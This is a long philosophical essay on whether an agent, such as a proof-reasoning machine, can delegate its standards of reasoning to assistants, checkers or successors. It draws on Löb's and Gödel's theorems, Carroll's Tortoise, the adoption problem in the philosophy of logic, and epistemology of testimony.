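# Can an agent outsource its standards of reasoning? The limits of deferring to proof-checkers and verified successors

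## What would it mean to outsource a standard of reasoning?

A standard of reasoning is whatever an agent uses to tell a good reason for a conclusion from a bad one. Agents, human or artificial, leave much of their thinking to others. A mathematician uses a colleague's lemma, and an engineer runs a program that checks a circuit design. They defer when they accept the result because the colleague or the program reports it, without checking the reasons for it themselves. An agent that outsourced a standard of reasoning would go further and let another process settle what counts as a good reason. Whether an agent can do that is partly a philosophical question and partly a mathematical one, since for agents that reason by formal proof there are theorems about how far one reasoner can rely on another.

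The mathematical side starts from a small example, which Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, adapts from a manuscript by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. A machine M reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual formal system for the natural numbers, though Weaver allows any system that contains PA. M may take a certain action only once it has proved a certain sentence A, its licensing condition. For example, the action might be switching on the controller of a chemical plant, and A might be the statement, translated into a statement about numbers, that the controller's program never opens two particular valves at once. Proving things is slow, so M builds an assistant that also reasons in PA and sends an alert when it has proved A. The question is whether M can act when it receives the alert.

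Weaver answers that M, as described, cannot. It has to fetch the proof and go through it line by line, even though it can foresee the result.

### Search, check and standard

M could delegate more or less of the work to its assistant. The least it could delegate is the search for a proof of A. The assistant can use any method to find the proof but must return it in full, and M acts only if every step passes M's own check. As long as that check works, even a careless or hostile assistant can do no worse than waste M's time.

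M can also delegate the check and accept the assistant's verdict that A has a proof. M still has its own standard, that a proof in PA is a good reason to believe A, and assumes the assistant has applied it correctly.

M can instead delegate the standard. The assistant might keep using PA, add an axiom, or decide that ten thousand successful test runs are as good as a proof, and M accepts its conclusions in every case.

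Whether M delegated only the check or the standard itself affects what M would count as a mistake. Suppose M learns, after the alert, that the assistant had slipped in an extra axiom. If M delegated only the check, the alert is now worthless to M, because the assistant did not do what M was relying on it to do. If M delegated the standard, M would see no mistake, because the assistant accepted the axiom and M kept no other test to judge it by.

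Delegating the search for proofs is uncontroversial. The dispute is over whether an agent can delegate the standard, and whether delegating the check amounts to delegating the standard. There is some reason to think it does. If M never looks at a proof, it draws the same conclusions from the alerts whether or not the assistant really uses PA, so its working standard seems to be "whatever the assistant reports". The natural reply is that M chose this assistant for a reason and would stop listening to it on learning of the extra axiom. The strength of that reply depends on what M's reason was and whether M can state it in its own logic.

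Choosing A is not part of the search or the check. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on formal methods (the use of mathematical proof to establish what programs do), likewise argues that the people who use such tools still decide what counts as the right question. The essay leaves open whether machines could learn to do this, but suggests that knowing what a human wants may be inseparable from being human.

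### Why not check everything?

The puzzle matters even if M can always fetch the proof and check it, because it comes from agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it is for a system to reason and pursue goals. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the part of this field that deals with agents that belong to the world they reason about. Such an agent can alter itself or build a successor, which is a later version of itself or a new agent that acts in its place. A successor is worth building only if it is more capable than the agent that builds it, so the first agent has to rely on reasoning that it will not carry out itself and perhaps could not follow.

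Demski and Garrabrant give the everyday example of a traveller who works out the roads to an unfamiliar city in advance but gives no thought to each footstep, trusting their later self with that. They call the general requirement Vingean reflection. An agent should be able to trust that its future self will apply its intelligence to the agent's goals, without being able to predict exactly what that future self will do.

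They also see no deep difference between building a successor and continuing to exist, since an agent's future self is one more part of its environment. This makes it harder than it first appears to distinguish M from its assistant. A reader of *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, an online essay about a machine in M's position, asked about a program that finds a proof of X, writes "a proof of X exists" to the hard drive and shuts down. After a restart, it reads the note. Is it now relying on its own reasoning or on somebody else's? A machine that accepts such notes has already delegated a check to its past self.

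The early work concerned agents that must prove an action acceptable before they take it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) later studied agents that choose by expected utility, weighing outcomes by their probabilities, in *Understanding Trust*. The question is now also practical, because AI agents propose changes to their own code and prompts. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Self-Improvement Problem* whether an automated gate can reliably decide which changes to accept.

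### Formal systems and proof-checkers

A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules of inference for deriving theorems from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* also requires a mechanical way to decide whether a given statement is an axiom. Without this requirement, one could "axiomatize" arithmetic by declaring every true statement about numbers an axiom, but nobody could tell whether a given line of a proof was allowed.

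PA meets the requirement. If x′ is the number after x, then 1 is 0′ and 2 is 0″. Two of PA's axioms define addition: x + 0 = x, and x + y′ = (x + y)′. These are enough to prove that 1 + 1 = 2.

1. 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, from the axiom for x + y′.
2. 0′ + 0 = 0′, from the axiom for x + 0.
3. 0′ + 0′ = 0″, from lines 1 and 2, putting equals for equals.

A proof in a formal system is a finite list like this one, in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A proof-checker is a program that decides whether a list is a proof. For line 1, it compares the symbols with the pattern x + y′ = (x + y)′ and finds a match, with 0′ for x and 0 for y. It can do this without any concept of number. A proof about the valves would be enormously longer, but checking it would take the same kind of steps.

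Finding a proof is harder than checking one. Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, distinguishes testing whether something is a proof from testing whether a sentence is a theorem, meaning that it has a proof. For a system like PA, there is an effective test (a procedure that always finishes with the right answer) for the first, but usually none for the second. M could search by brute force, running the checker on every string of symbols in order of length. M will eventually find a proof of A if there is one. Otherwise the search never ends, and M may never learn that A has no proof. Even when a proof exists, the search is hopelessly long in practice. A proof of a hundred symbols would be very short, yet an alphabet of twenty symbols gives about 10¹³⁰ strings of that length.

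Ordinary arithmetic shows the same lopsidedness. Someone working by hand could spend years looking for a divisor of 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, but anyone given the factors 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287 can show that it isn't prime with one multiplication.

Deference about proofs is tempting because, if checking is mechanical, two machines that run the same correct checker on the same text must reach the same verdict, and it seems not to matter which one does the work. *Morality Isn't Logical*, an essay on the limits of moral argument, points out that this is unusual. Logic has a method for verifying, with a high degree of certainty, that an argument is a proof, but there is no such method for moral arguments, which people constantly counter with others that reach the opposite conclusion. An agent that asks for moral advice therefore gets back nothing it can run through a checker, so it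 can hardly delegate the search for an answer and keep the checking for itself.

### A proof of A, and a proof that A is provable

PA's sentences are only about numbers. But sentences and proofs are strings of symbols, and we can assign every string a code number, much as a computer does when it stores text. "The number p codes a proof of the sentence whose code is a" is then a relation between two numbers, and PA can express it. PA can therefore also express that some number codes a proof of A. Logicians write this statement □A, and it is what the alert gives M. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of a logic textbook, warns that the notation is a little misleading, because □A contains only the numeral for A's code, not A itself. If A is about the valves, □A is about the existence of a (probably huge) number with certain arithmetical properties.

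M knows the assistant's program and can work out that it sends an alert only after a complete PA proof of A. Assuming the hardware worked correctly, M can therefore establish □A, but M's licensing condition is A.

The distinction matters for M, though it will seem pedantic to most people, who simply believe A once they learn that it has a valid proof. M reasons inside PA, so to get from □A to A it would need "if □A, then A" as a theorem. A comment under *Naturalistic trust among AIs* notes that PA does not in general prove this implication or its converse, even though a mathematician who trusts PA can show from outside that PA proves A exactly when it proves □A.

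This gap can arise even without an assistant. Weaver imagines that M has a short proof of □A, and even an algorithm that would provably write out the proof of A, but that the proof of A is so astronomically long that M will never finish writing it. M has shown that A is provable but is still not permitted to act.

### Consistency, soundness and Gödel's second theorem

The step from □A to A is safe if PA is trustworthy, and logicians have two measures of that. One is consistency, which means that the system does not prove a contradiction. Adding the axiom 0′ = 0 to PA makes it inconsistent, because PA already proves that 0′ and 0 differ. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so an M with this extra axiom could prove any licensing condition and would be free to do anything.

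Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency. A system is sound if it proves only true sentences. A toy system whose only axiom is 2 + 2 = 5, with no rules for deriving anything else, is consistent because it never contradicts itself, but it is not sound. Inside PA, one can express PA's soundness only as a collection of sentences of the form "if □A, then A", one for each sentence A. This collection is called the soundness schema, and it is what M lacks. Consistency is in effect the special case where A is 0 = 1, since "if □(0 = 1), then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that 0 = 1 has no proof.

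Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which he announced in 1931, is that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it can prove its own consistency. PA has enough. So if PA is consistent it cannot prove that it is, and it cannot prove the whole soundness schema either. (Löb's theorem is sharper still: PA proves "if □A, then A" only for those sentences A that it proves anyway.)

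A system's proof of its own consistency would be no evidence for it, because, as *The Unprovability of Consistency* observes, an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. The lack of such a proof therefore takes no guarantee away from M. The harder problem is getting help from another system. A system weaker than PA cannot prove PA consistent, because PA could then prove it too. A stronger system, such as standard set theory, can. But if M builds an assistant that reasons in set theory and asks it whether PA is consistent, M can use the answer only by accepting set theory's axioms as good reasons, and those go beyond anything M accepts now. Accepting them on that basis would be a modest case of delegating the standard of reasoning.

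The theorem also gives a more worrying example of a consistent but unsound system: PA with an added axiom stating that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, it cannot refute this axiom, so the enlarged system is also consistent, even though the axiom is false. An assistant that reasoned in this system would never contradict itself, and every proof it sent would follow the system's rules. But it would also prove that a program searching for a PA proof of 0 = 1 will eventually find one. If M's licensing condition were that this program eventually stops, and M accepted the assistant's verdict, M would act on a falsehood.

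So M cannot defer to its assistant just because the assistant follows some set of rules faithfully. M must also believe that the rules lead to truth, which PA cannot prove about its own rules. One response, from *escaping the loebian obstacle*, is that an agent reasoning in a logic must already believe, outside that logic, that the logic is sound before it can confidently apply anything it derives. On this view, M already relies on PA's soundness when it acts on its own proof of A. Accepting the assistant's proof requires no further assumption, so delegating the check would not change M's standard.

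That view is attractive, but it assumes that M itself believes PA is sound, and it isn't obvious that Weaver's machine does. M acts when it has proved A because its builders designed it to. The builders may be the only ones who believe PA is sound, in which case M has relied on their standard from the start.

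## Why might an agent be unable to hand over its standards completely?

Something in M leads it from a finished proof of its licensing condition to switching on the controller. If M stops reading proofs and waits for the alert, something must still lead it from the alert to the same act. The case against complete outsourcing starts from this remaining step. It concerns agents that rely on a process for a reason, which excludes an electrical relay that closes whenever the alert arrives. The relay has no reason for closing, and nobody would say it has standards.

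### The regress argument

The argument runs as follows.

1. An agent that relies on a process for a reason judges that the process is reliable on the matter at hand, and reads its output correctly.
2. Both the judgement and the reading take a standard of reasoning.
3. The agent either applies that standard itself or takes the judgement from another process.
4. If it takes the judgement from another process, it relies on that process for a reason too, so premise 1 applies again.
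5. The agent therefore faces a series of processes that never ends, a series that comes back to a process already in it, or a series that stops at a standard the agent applies itself.
6. A finite agent cannot complete an endless series, and a circle gives it no reason to trust any member of the circle.
7. So an agent that relies on any process for a reason applies some standard itself.

Line 5 follows from the four before it, and line 7 from lines 5 and 6.

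Suppose M does not know how good its assistant is and asks an auditor, which says the assistant is reliable. M now has to decide whether to trust the auditor. It may well do so, perhaps because the auditor has caught bad assistants before. But then M is applying its own standard, that a record of past catches is a reason to believe the next report.

M must be able to read an assistant's output even when the assistant's reliability is beyond doubt. Suppose a perfect assistant works on two sentences, M's licensing condition and a similar sentence about a different pair of valves. When it proves one of them, it sends that sentence's code number, and M has to match the number to the right sentence. M could use an interpreter to do the matching, but then it would have to read the interpreter's message. Even if the output were a single light, M would still have to take the light to mean "proved"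 and not, say, "search abandoned".

It would be circular for M to rely on the assistant to certify its own reliability. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so even the worst possible assistant could certify itself. Agreement among fifty processes that all certify one another may count for something, as a philosopher who thinks that beliefs can support one another might argue. But M would then be judging the fifty by how well they agree, and it would be applying that test itself.

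Ancient sceptics used the same choice between regress, circle and stopping point to argue that nobody is justified in believing anything. The argument about M supports only the weaker conclusion that M itself applies the standard at which it stops, whether or not that standard is a good one.

The argument depends mostly on premise 1, and critics point to simple theorem provers and animals, which seem to get things right without judging how they do it. Someone who accepts premise 1 may still doubt premise 3, which says the standard must be either in the agent or in another process. They might propose writing the standard down and giving it to M as information. M's memory would then contain the sentence "if the assistant sends an alert, the licensing condition is true", and M would seem to have nothing left to supply.

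### What the Tortoise would not do

Lewis Carroll, the author of the *Alice* books and a logician, published the classic reply to this proposal in the journal *Mind* in 1895. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise and is sitting on its back. The Tortoise offers him another race-course, one that most people think they can finish in two or three steps. It picks two steps and a conclusion from the first proposition of Euclid, and Achilles writes them in his notebook. (Carroll's letters have nothing to do with M's sentence A.)

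- **A:** Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B:** The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- **Z:** The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles thinks any schoolchild would grant that Z follows from A and B. The Tortoise then describes two readers who, it suggests, do not yet have to accept Z. One of them agrees that Z would follow but doubts that A and B are true. The other accepts A and B but doubts this conditional statement:

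- **C:** If A and B are true, Z must be true.

In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", the Tortoise asks Achilles to treat it as a reader who accepts premises A and B but doubts C, the claim that if A and B are true, Z must be true. It then asks him to force it, by logic, to accept Z.

Achilles asks it to accept C. The Tortoise agrees as soon as he has written C down, so the notebook now contains A, B, C and Z. Achilles tells the Tortoise that it must accept Z at last, because Z follows from the other three. The Tortoise replies that he has just stated another conditional, and that it might fail to see the truth of this one too:

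- **D:** If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

It grants D as well, once D is in the notebook, and still declines Z. Achilles protests that Logic would now take the Tortoise by the throat. Anything Logic has to tell it is worth writing down, says the Tortoise, and it has him enter one more line:

- **E:** If A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true.

When the narrator passes the spot again some months later, Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps so far and says there are several million more to come.

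A reader who accepts C can get to Z by modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q". The Tortoise accepts every statement it hears but never makes that inference. Writing the inference down as D only gives the Tortoise another statement to accept. Getting from the longer list to Z takes a further inference, and the Tortoise still has to make it even after it is written down as E.

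A badly written proof-checker would behave the same way without any stubbornness. Suppose a programmer forgets to include rules of inference, so the checker accepts only lines that are on its list of axioms. The list contains P and "if P then Q", but the checker rejects Q. The programmer adds the axiom "if P and (if P then Q), then Q". The checker accepts that line but still rejects Q, and adding more axioms of this form would not change the result. The programmer could fix the problem with a few lines of code that make the checker accept Q whenever P and "if P then Q" appear earlier in the proof. The program has to apply the rule, and adding the rule to the list of axioms doesn't make it do so.

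The dialogue shows that no number of premises will bring someone to a conclusion if they make no inferences. That is enough to defeat the proposal about M's memory, because the stored sentence about alerts is just another premise until M uses it. The dialogue does not show that ordinary arguments need infinitely many premises. If Z follows from A and B, nobody needs C to infer it, and if Z doesn't follow, C is false and the Tortoise should not have granted it. The Tortoise also moves to a different kind of doubt, since a reader who doubts C has missed something about equality, while one who doubts D has missed something about the word "if". A good explanation might convince a sincere doubter of C, who could then go straight on to Z.

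### Quine's conventions

Carroll's dialogue drew no responses from serious logicians in his lifetime, although an earlier logical puzzle of his had drawn immediate ones, as Abeles and Moktefi (2017) note in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later used the dialogue in *Truth by Convention* to argue against the idea that the truths of logic are true because people have decided to use words like "if" and "not" in a certain way.

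Logic has infinitely many truths, so people could not establish each one by a separate convention. They would need general conventions, such as one that counts a sentence y as true whenever some sentence x is true and "if x then y" is true. Suppose "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet" both count as true. Using the convention to conclude that "the street is wet" is true already requires drawing a consequence from an if-then statement, which is the kind of inference the convention was supposed to establish.

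1. Put "it is raining" for x and "the street is wet" for y in the convention.
2. This gives: if "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet" are both true, then "the street is wet" is true.
3. They are both true.
4. So "the street is wet" is true.

The step from lines 2 and 3 to line 4 is modus ponens, which the convention was meant to establish. Line 1 also requires logic, because it applies a general statement to a particular case. Cohnitz and Nicolai quote Quine on this point in *How to adopt a logic*: "logic is needed for inferring logic from the conventions".

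One way Quine saw around the difficulty was for people to assign truth to sentences individually, which would leave them no general convention to apply. But there are infinitely many logical truths, so this is impossible. Similarly, M would need no general rule if its builders wired one particular alert to one particular switch, but M wants an assistant that can report on sentences nobody listed in advance.

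People might instead adopt a convention through their behaviour and put it into words afterwards, much as they speak a language before anyone writes its grammar. Quine conceded that this fits what people do. But he thought such behaviour was hard to tell apart from that of people who simply hold firm beliefs, so calling it a "convention" no longer explained anything.

That is much less of a problem for M than for a theory of logical truth. M has its logic in just this way, because its builders wrote a program that carries out modus ponens rather than telling M that modus ponens is valid. M followed the rule before it had any sentence about the rule, and would still follow it if it never acquired one.

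### The adoption problem

Quine later argued that logic is open to revision in the light of experience, like the rest of science. Saul Kripke thought that Quine's own earlier objection refuted this view. Kripke made the case in a seminar and a lecture in 1974, and an edited text of the lecture appeared as Kripke (2024), *The Question of Logic*. *The Question of Logic* responds directly to Hilary Putnam's proposal that physicists should adopt a non-classical logic to make sense of quantum mechanics. Kripke replies that people can't adopt a logic the way they adopt a scientific theory, because they need logical principles to work out what follows from any theory, including a theory of logic.

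Romina Padró, who now publishes as Birman, named this difficulty the adoption problem. *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic* (Birman 2024) divides adoption into two phases. A person first accepts a basic logical principle and then, because they have accepted it, begins to infer in accordance with it. The problem is that for certain basic principles, nobody can get from the first phase to the second.

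Kripke's example is a cooperative person who cannot see that a universal statement implies its instances. *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic* (Fairbank and Hlobil, 2025) calls this person the Adopter. The Adopter believes that all ravens are black and knows that there is a raven in a closed box, but cannot say what colour it is. You explain that every universal statement implies each of its instances. The Adopter trusts you and accepts this, but still doesn't know whether the raven in the box is black.

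To use what you said, the Adopter would have to reason that all universal statements imply their instances, that "all ravens are black" is a universal statement, and that it therefore implies its instances. But this applies a claim about all things of some kind to one of them, which is the step the Adopter cannot make. Only somebody who already reasons by the rule can use a statement of it, and that person has no need to adopt it. The failure isn't due to bad faith, because the Adopter, unlike the Tortoise, is willing to accept whatever logic requires.

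Kripke and Birman do not deny that people can come to reason by new rules. A blow to the head or a pill might cause such a change. Fairbank and Hlobil mention these cases because the debate is about rational change, and a change caused by a blow to the head isn't rational. Training is harder to classify. On one view they survey, inference is a skill, and a coach could correct the Adopter case by case until the right habit formed. The Adopter would then have acquired the rule through practice rather than by accepting a statement of it.

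Philosophers also dispute how many rules the problem affects. Cohnitz and Nicolai consider someone who cannot infer "something is white" from "this piece of paper is white". You tell this person that if a description fits a particular thing, then it fits something. The person sees that the paper is an instance of this pattern, applies modus ponens, and concludes that something is white. The person can adopt the new rule because using it requires modus ponens and the ability to see a particular case as an instance of a pattern, but doesn't require already having the rule. Cohnitz and Nicolai conclude that people with some basic reasoning skills can rationally revise their logic, though they accept that people cannot adopt those basic skills.

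In *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, Boghossian and Wright (2024) question Kripke's assumption that a reasoner follows a rule by inferring from a statement of it. A chess player might castle this way, checking that the king and rook have not moved, that the squares between them are empty and so on, and concluding that castling is allowed. If every rule worked like that, every use of a rule would involve a further inference. Boghossian and Wright think one can resist this assumption, but they then argue for a different adoption problem. Fairbank and Hlobil trace this problem to language, because any statement of how to reason with certain logical words has to use those same words. So giving up Kripke's assumption does not by itself make every rule adoptable.

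An assistant cannot give M every rule of reasoning by sending messages. If M lacked the rule that the Adopter cannot adopt, a report that the rule is valid would be useless to it, however reliable the assistant. An engineer could instead edit M's program so that M reasons by the rule. M would not have outsourced this standard, even though it came from outside, because M would be applying it itself. The regress argument is about who applies a standard, regardless of who chose it.

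### What a reflective agent has to accept

A reasoner needs more than a logical rule. Jessica Taylor, a writer on agent foundations, argues more broadly in the online essay *Is Requires Ought* that every factual claim depends, explicitly or implicitly, on at least one claim about what ought to happen.

The essay's main example is a person who believes there is a plate on their desk because they see it. They can explain that their visual system serves to give them accurate information about nearby objects, and that it is working well. "Working well" here means doing what it ought to do. They might add that the world they see has been coherent for years, but they know this from memory, and memory ought to preserve what happened. They can examine any part of their mind only by using other parts, which they hold to some norm as they do so.

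Taylor argues that norms also determine what a claim means. Unless readers hold themselves to reading "+" as addition, "Fermat's last theorem is true" is meaningless rather than doubtful. This matches premise 1, which requires an agent to read a process's output correctly.

In the discussion below the essay, Taylor explains that an agent believes it "ought" to do something, in the sense used here, if it acts to make sure that it does it. This "ought" need not be moral. Someone checking a proof tries to interpret the notation correctly, and unless they at least try, they can't justifiably believe they have checked it. The same discussion has a shorter argument about a reflective agent, which believes some claim X and believes it has good grounds for X.

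- The agent believes that its belief in X comes from a system that functions well, and that the agent is itself an essential part of that system.
- The system could not function well unless its essential parts did, so the agent believes that it does its own part well.
- Doing it well is a narrow target that nothing hits reliably by accident, so the agent believes that it is trying to do it well.
- Trying to do something well is holding oneself to a norm. If the agent believed that it held itself to a norm and did not, it would be incoherent, so it does hold itself to one.

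A commenter replied that the interesting steps are from doing well to trying, and from trying to having a norm. That seems right. M may do its part well because its builders tried, even if M itself isn't trying to do anything. The argument is more persuasive for an agent that can ask where its beliefs come from and wants an answer.

Another commenter objected that a theorem prover based on PA produces factual claims that depend on no "ought" at all. Taylor answered by turning to the mathematician who uses the prover, and listed some of the norms that this person relies on:

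- The prover's axioms ought to be the official axioms of PA, from a trustworthy source such as a textbook.
- The prover ought to be free of bugs and prove only valid theorems.
- The programmer ought to reason about the code and test it.
- The user ought to learn the notation, understand it, and enter well-formed statements.

If people or software fall short of these norms, the mathematician has less justification for believing the prover's results. Others can do most of the work on the list. A colleague can compare the axioms with the textbook, and the programmer can test the prover. The mathematician still has to hold them to the norms, which means, for example, treating news that the prover is untested as a reason to doubt its theorems. The norm about notation applies to the mathematician directly. A user who wants to know whether two valves are ever open together, but mistakenly enters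 a statement about whether they are ever closed together, may get a correct proof of the wrong statement.

Taylor also makes the point about reliability with probabilities. Let R be the event that some system reports X. Suppose an agent thinks X is as likely as not, so that P(X) = 0.5, and thinks the system would report X whether or not X were true, so that P(R | X) = P(R | not-X) = 1. The agent cannot also be certain of X once it hears the report, because Bayes' theorem gives

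P(X | R) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

The agent has learned nothing from the report. Now suppose the agent thinks the system would report X nine times in ten if X were true and once in a thousand if it were false. Then P(X | R) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.0005), or about 0.999. The report is the same in both cases, and the results differ only because the agent's beliefs about the system differ. Those two conditional probabilities express the judgement of reliability in premise 1 as numbers. M could get them from another process, but to weigh the answer it would need a view of how that process behaves.

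### A second checker for M

Suppose M's builders do not fully trust the assistant. They add a checker to verify each of its proofs and a second to verify the first checker. Engineers do something like this with real proof-checkers, and it can help a great deal.

The second checker might just repeat the work of the first. If each passes one bad proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will pass only one bad proof in a million. If they run the same faulty code, the figure stays at one in a thousand. So M's confidence should depend heavily on whether the errors are independent. Agreement between the checkers doesn't show that they are, since two copies of the same faulty program would always agree.

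The second checker might instead examine the first checker's program and report that it accepts only genuine PA proofs. To use this report, M has to reason roughly as follows.

1. Whatever the second checker reports about a program is true.
2. It reports that the first checker accepts only PA proofs.
3. So the first checker accepts only PA proofs.
4. The first checker has accepted the assistant's text as a proof of the licensing condition.
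5. So the licensing condition has a PA proof.

M infers lines 3 and 5 itself, each time by applying a general statement to a single case, which the Adopter could not do. M also needs a source for line 1. If the source is the second checker, the argument is circular. If it is a third checker, the argument gets longer and starts with a new line about the third checker, which needs a source as well. Having the first checker examine the second doesn't solve the problem, because if both wrongly count 0′ = 0 among the axioms of PA, each will approve the other.

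M has still gained a lot. It has replaced a proof of perhaps millions of lines with a five-line argument, although that argument reaches only □A, not the licensing condition itself. More checkers could give line 1 better support, but M would still have to draw the last inference.

### How much the agent must keep

The conclusion in line 7 is that whenever an agent relies on a process for a reason, it applies some standard itself. It does not follow that the agent keeps the same standard in every case. M might judge its assistant by a test record and the auditor by its source code, and it might later hand over either judgement while using the other.

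It also doesn't follow that M has to keep PA or the ability to check a proof. The literature on adoption suggests that the minimum a reasoner needs could be small. In an abstract for a workshop cosponsored by the Saul Kripke Center, one speaker argues that the adoption problem applies only to restricted versions of some classical rules. On this view, people must already have a "quite minimal" logic to adopt any new rule. That logic includes rules for moving between a sentence and the claim that the sentence is true, which lead to paradox in classical logic. So the minimum may not even be a fragment of classical logic.

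An agent that accepts everything its assistant reports still applies the standard "accept what the assistant reports". If it has a reason for doing so, it also applies whatever standard makes that reason a good one. The agent therefore retains some standard, but the regress argument does not show how large that standard must be. It could be all of Peano arithmetic, or little more than the ability to recognise an alert and apply one general rule about alerts.

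## Can deference be justified without judging the process oneself?

The regress argument depends on its first premise, that an agent relying on a process for a reason judges the process to be reliable. But people usually believe what they see, what they remember and what strangers tell them about train times without having any view on whether eyesight, memory or strangers are reliable, and it would be odd to call all these beliefs unjustified. If M can rely on its assistant in the same way, it might be justified in accepting the alerts without having judged the assistant.

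### Provers and cats

The commenter who raised the theorem prover against Taylor's essay also argued that a prover based on PA outputs the same theorems whether it runs alone or as part of a larger agent with desires, so its theorems cannot start to depend on norms when somebody uses it. Another commenter gave the example of a cat, whose brain seems to produce a useful map of the room. The cat gets around the furniture without thinking that its eyes are for anything. The claim that the cat implicitly holds its eyes to a norm would predict nothing new, and neither would a similar claim about a rock.

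Taylor replied that a prover cannot answer a question like "what is the origin of my axioms?". Anyone who says it has beliefs is already treating it as having a function, which it could fail to perform if it broke. The cat probably doesn't reflect either, so the argument doesn't apply to the cat, but it does apply to a person who wonders what the cat knows. Taylor's claim is about knowledge with some internal structure of justification, held by an agent that can ask at least once why that knowledge is likely to be correct.

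The critic thought this was a large concession. Humans rarely reflect on where their beliefs come from, and since reflection is difficult, evolution should mostly produce creatures that are coherent but unreflective. Taylor answered that coherence requires some trust in the source, because an agent is incoherent if it traces its beliefs to a source that does not systematically produce correct ones. The critic pointed out that this holds only for an agent with beliefs about its sources, so an M with no opinion about its assistant does not contradict itself.

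Whether M ought to have an opinion is a separate question. Hanson (2025), in *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)*, argues that norms of belief belong to activities such as inquiry, as the norms of chess belong to chess. Someone at a convention centre idly notices that everybody coming out of a certain door has a dog. They have excellent evidence that the next person will have one too, but if they don't care, they do nothing wrong by forming no belief about it. Likewise, a chess player who leaves to take a phone call breaks no norm of chess by never making the move they should have made. If the person at the convention centre were curious, they would go wrong by forming no belief. Lack of interest excuses only the absence of a belief, not believing a contradiction.

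Hanson's account is not about machines, but it suggests that Taylor's argument applies only when an agent is not inquiring into what it relies on, as with the cat and its eyesight or the prover and its axioms. M would likewise have no duty to assess its assistant if the question never came up, but it has come up because M is trying to find out whether it can act on the alert.

### Reliable without knowing it

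Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can show that it does. On this view, if the assistant is reliable, M's belief in its reports is justified, whatever M thinks of the assistant. M doesn't need an auditor to check the assistant, so there is no regress of auditors checking other auditors.

Paul Boghossian rejects the simple form of this view in his half of *Blind Reasoning*, by Boghossian and Williamson. One of his examples, from the philosopher Laurence BonJour, is Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects who has no evidence for or against his having any such power. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. Boghossian thinks Norman is plainly not justified, because it is irresponsible to hold a belief on that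 basis.

The same problem arises for inference. Suppose someone learns that x, y and z are positive whole numbers and that n is a whole number greater than 2, and concludes at once that xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. This inference never leads from truth to falsehood, since it is an instance of Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved. But someone who knows nothing of Wiles's proof is not justified in drawing the conclusion. Reliabilists sometimes reply that they meant only simple inferences. Boghossian asks what "simple" could mean except that the thinker can easily see that the inference is valid, in which case the thinker is justified by seeing that it is valid.

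A reliabilist can add that the believer must have no reason to distrust the process, and Boghossian accepts that this deals with some counterexamples. But this condition doesn't exclude Norman, who has no view of his clairvoyance either way. A reliabilist could still insist that Norman is justified, and the example doesn't refute that position.

M is better placed than Norman because it knows the assistant's program and can work out when the program sends an alert. That seems to be why trusting the alert looks sensible and trusting a sudden conviction about the President does not. But this knowledge is what the first premise requires.

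### Burge and the right to take someone's word

In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their proof depended on a computer's check of 1,834 configurations, which would have taken far too long by hand. Some philosophers concluded that belief in the theorem therefore depended on the empirical premise that carefully written programs reliably output truths. This premise is the kind of reliability judgement that the regress argument requires.

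In "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998), Tyler Burge denied that mathematicians need such a premise. Someone in the middle of a long proof who remembers proving a lemma yesterday uses it without first testing their memory or adding a premise about memory to the proof. Appel and Haken's program went through the cases as they would have done, only faster and without the fatigue. Burge therefore thought they could rely on it in the same way and accept the printout unless they had reason to think the machine was faulty.

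Burge calls this sort of right an entitlement. As Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, explains, it has a negative and a positive side. The believer needs no prior argument that the source is reliable, but the knowledge does arise through the source's actual reliability in normal conditions. This is close to reliabilism, though according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge holds that no entitlement consists purely in reliability. His argument for accepting what others report has three steps:

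- Speech and writing are signs of propositional thought, which is thought with a content that can be true or false.
- Propositional thought is a sign of a rational source.
- Rational sources can be relied on to present the truth.

Graham gives the example of Sally, who knows that 65,537 is prime and tells Rick. Rick can come to know it too without grasping Sally's proof, but the proof is still part of how he came to know it. If Sally had only been guessing, Rick's belief would still have some warrant, but on Burge's view it would not be knowledge, even though the number is prime.

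Burge originally held that a warrant like Rick's could be a priori, meaning that it drew no support from sense experience. By 2011 he had changed his mind, because Rick has to see or hear Sally's words, and this perception contributes to the warrant. The change doesn't support the regress argument, because Burge still held that Rick needs no prior proof of Sally's reliability.

Default trust can seem too generous. Suppose M accepts a hundred alerts by default. Each time, it notes that the assistant reported a sentence and that the sentence is true, and it then concludes that the assistant has been right a hundred times out of a hundred. Critics have made this "bootstrapping" objection to views like Burge's about perception. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge answers that the induction is at fault, not the entitlement. That seems right, since M's record could not have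 contained a failure. But if M cannot use the record, it still has no evidence about how good its assistant is, even after a hundred alerts.

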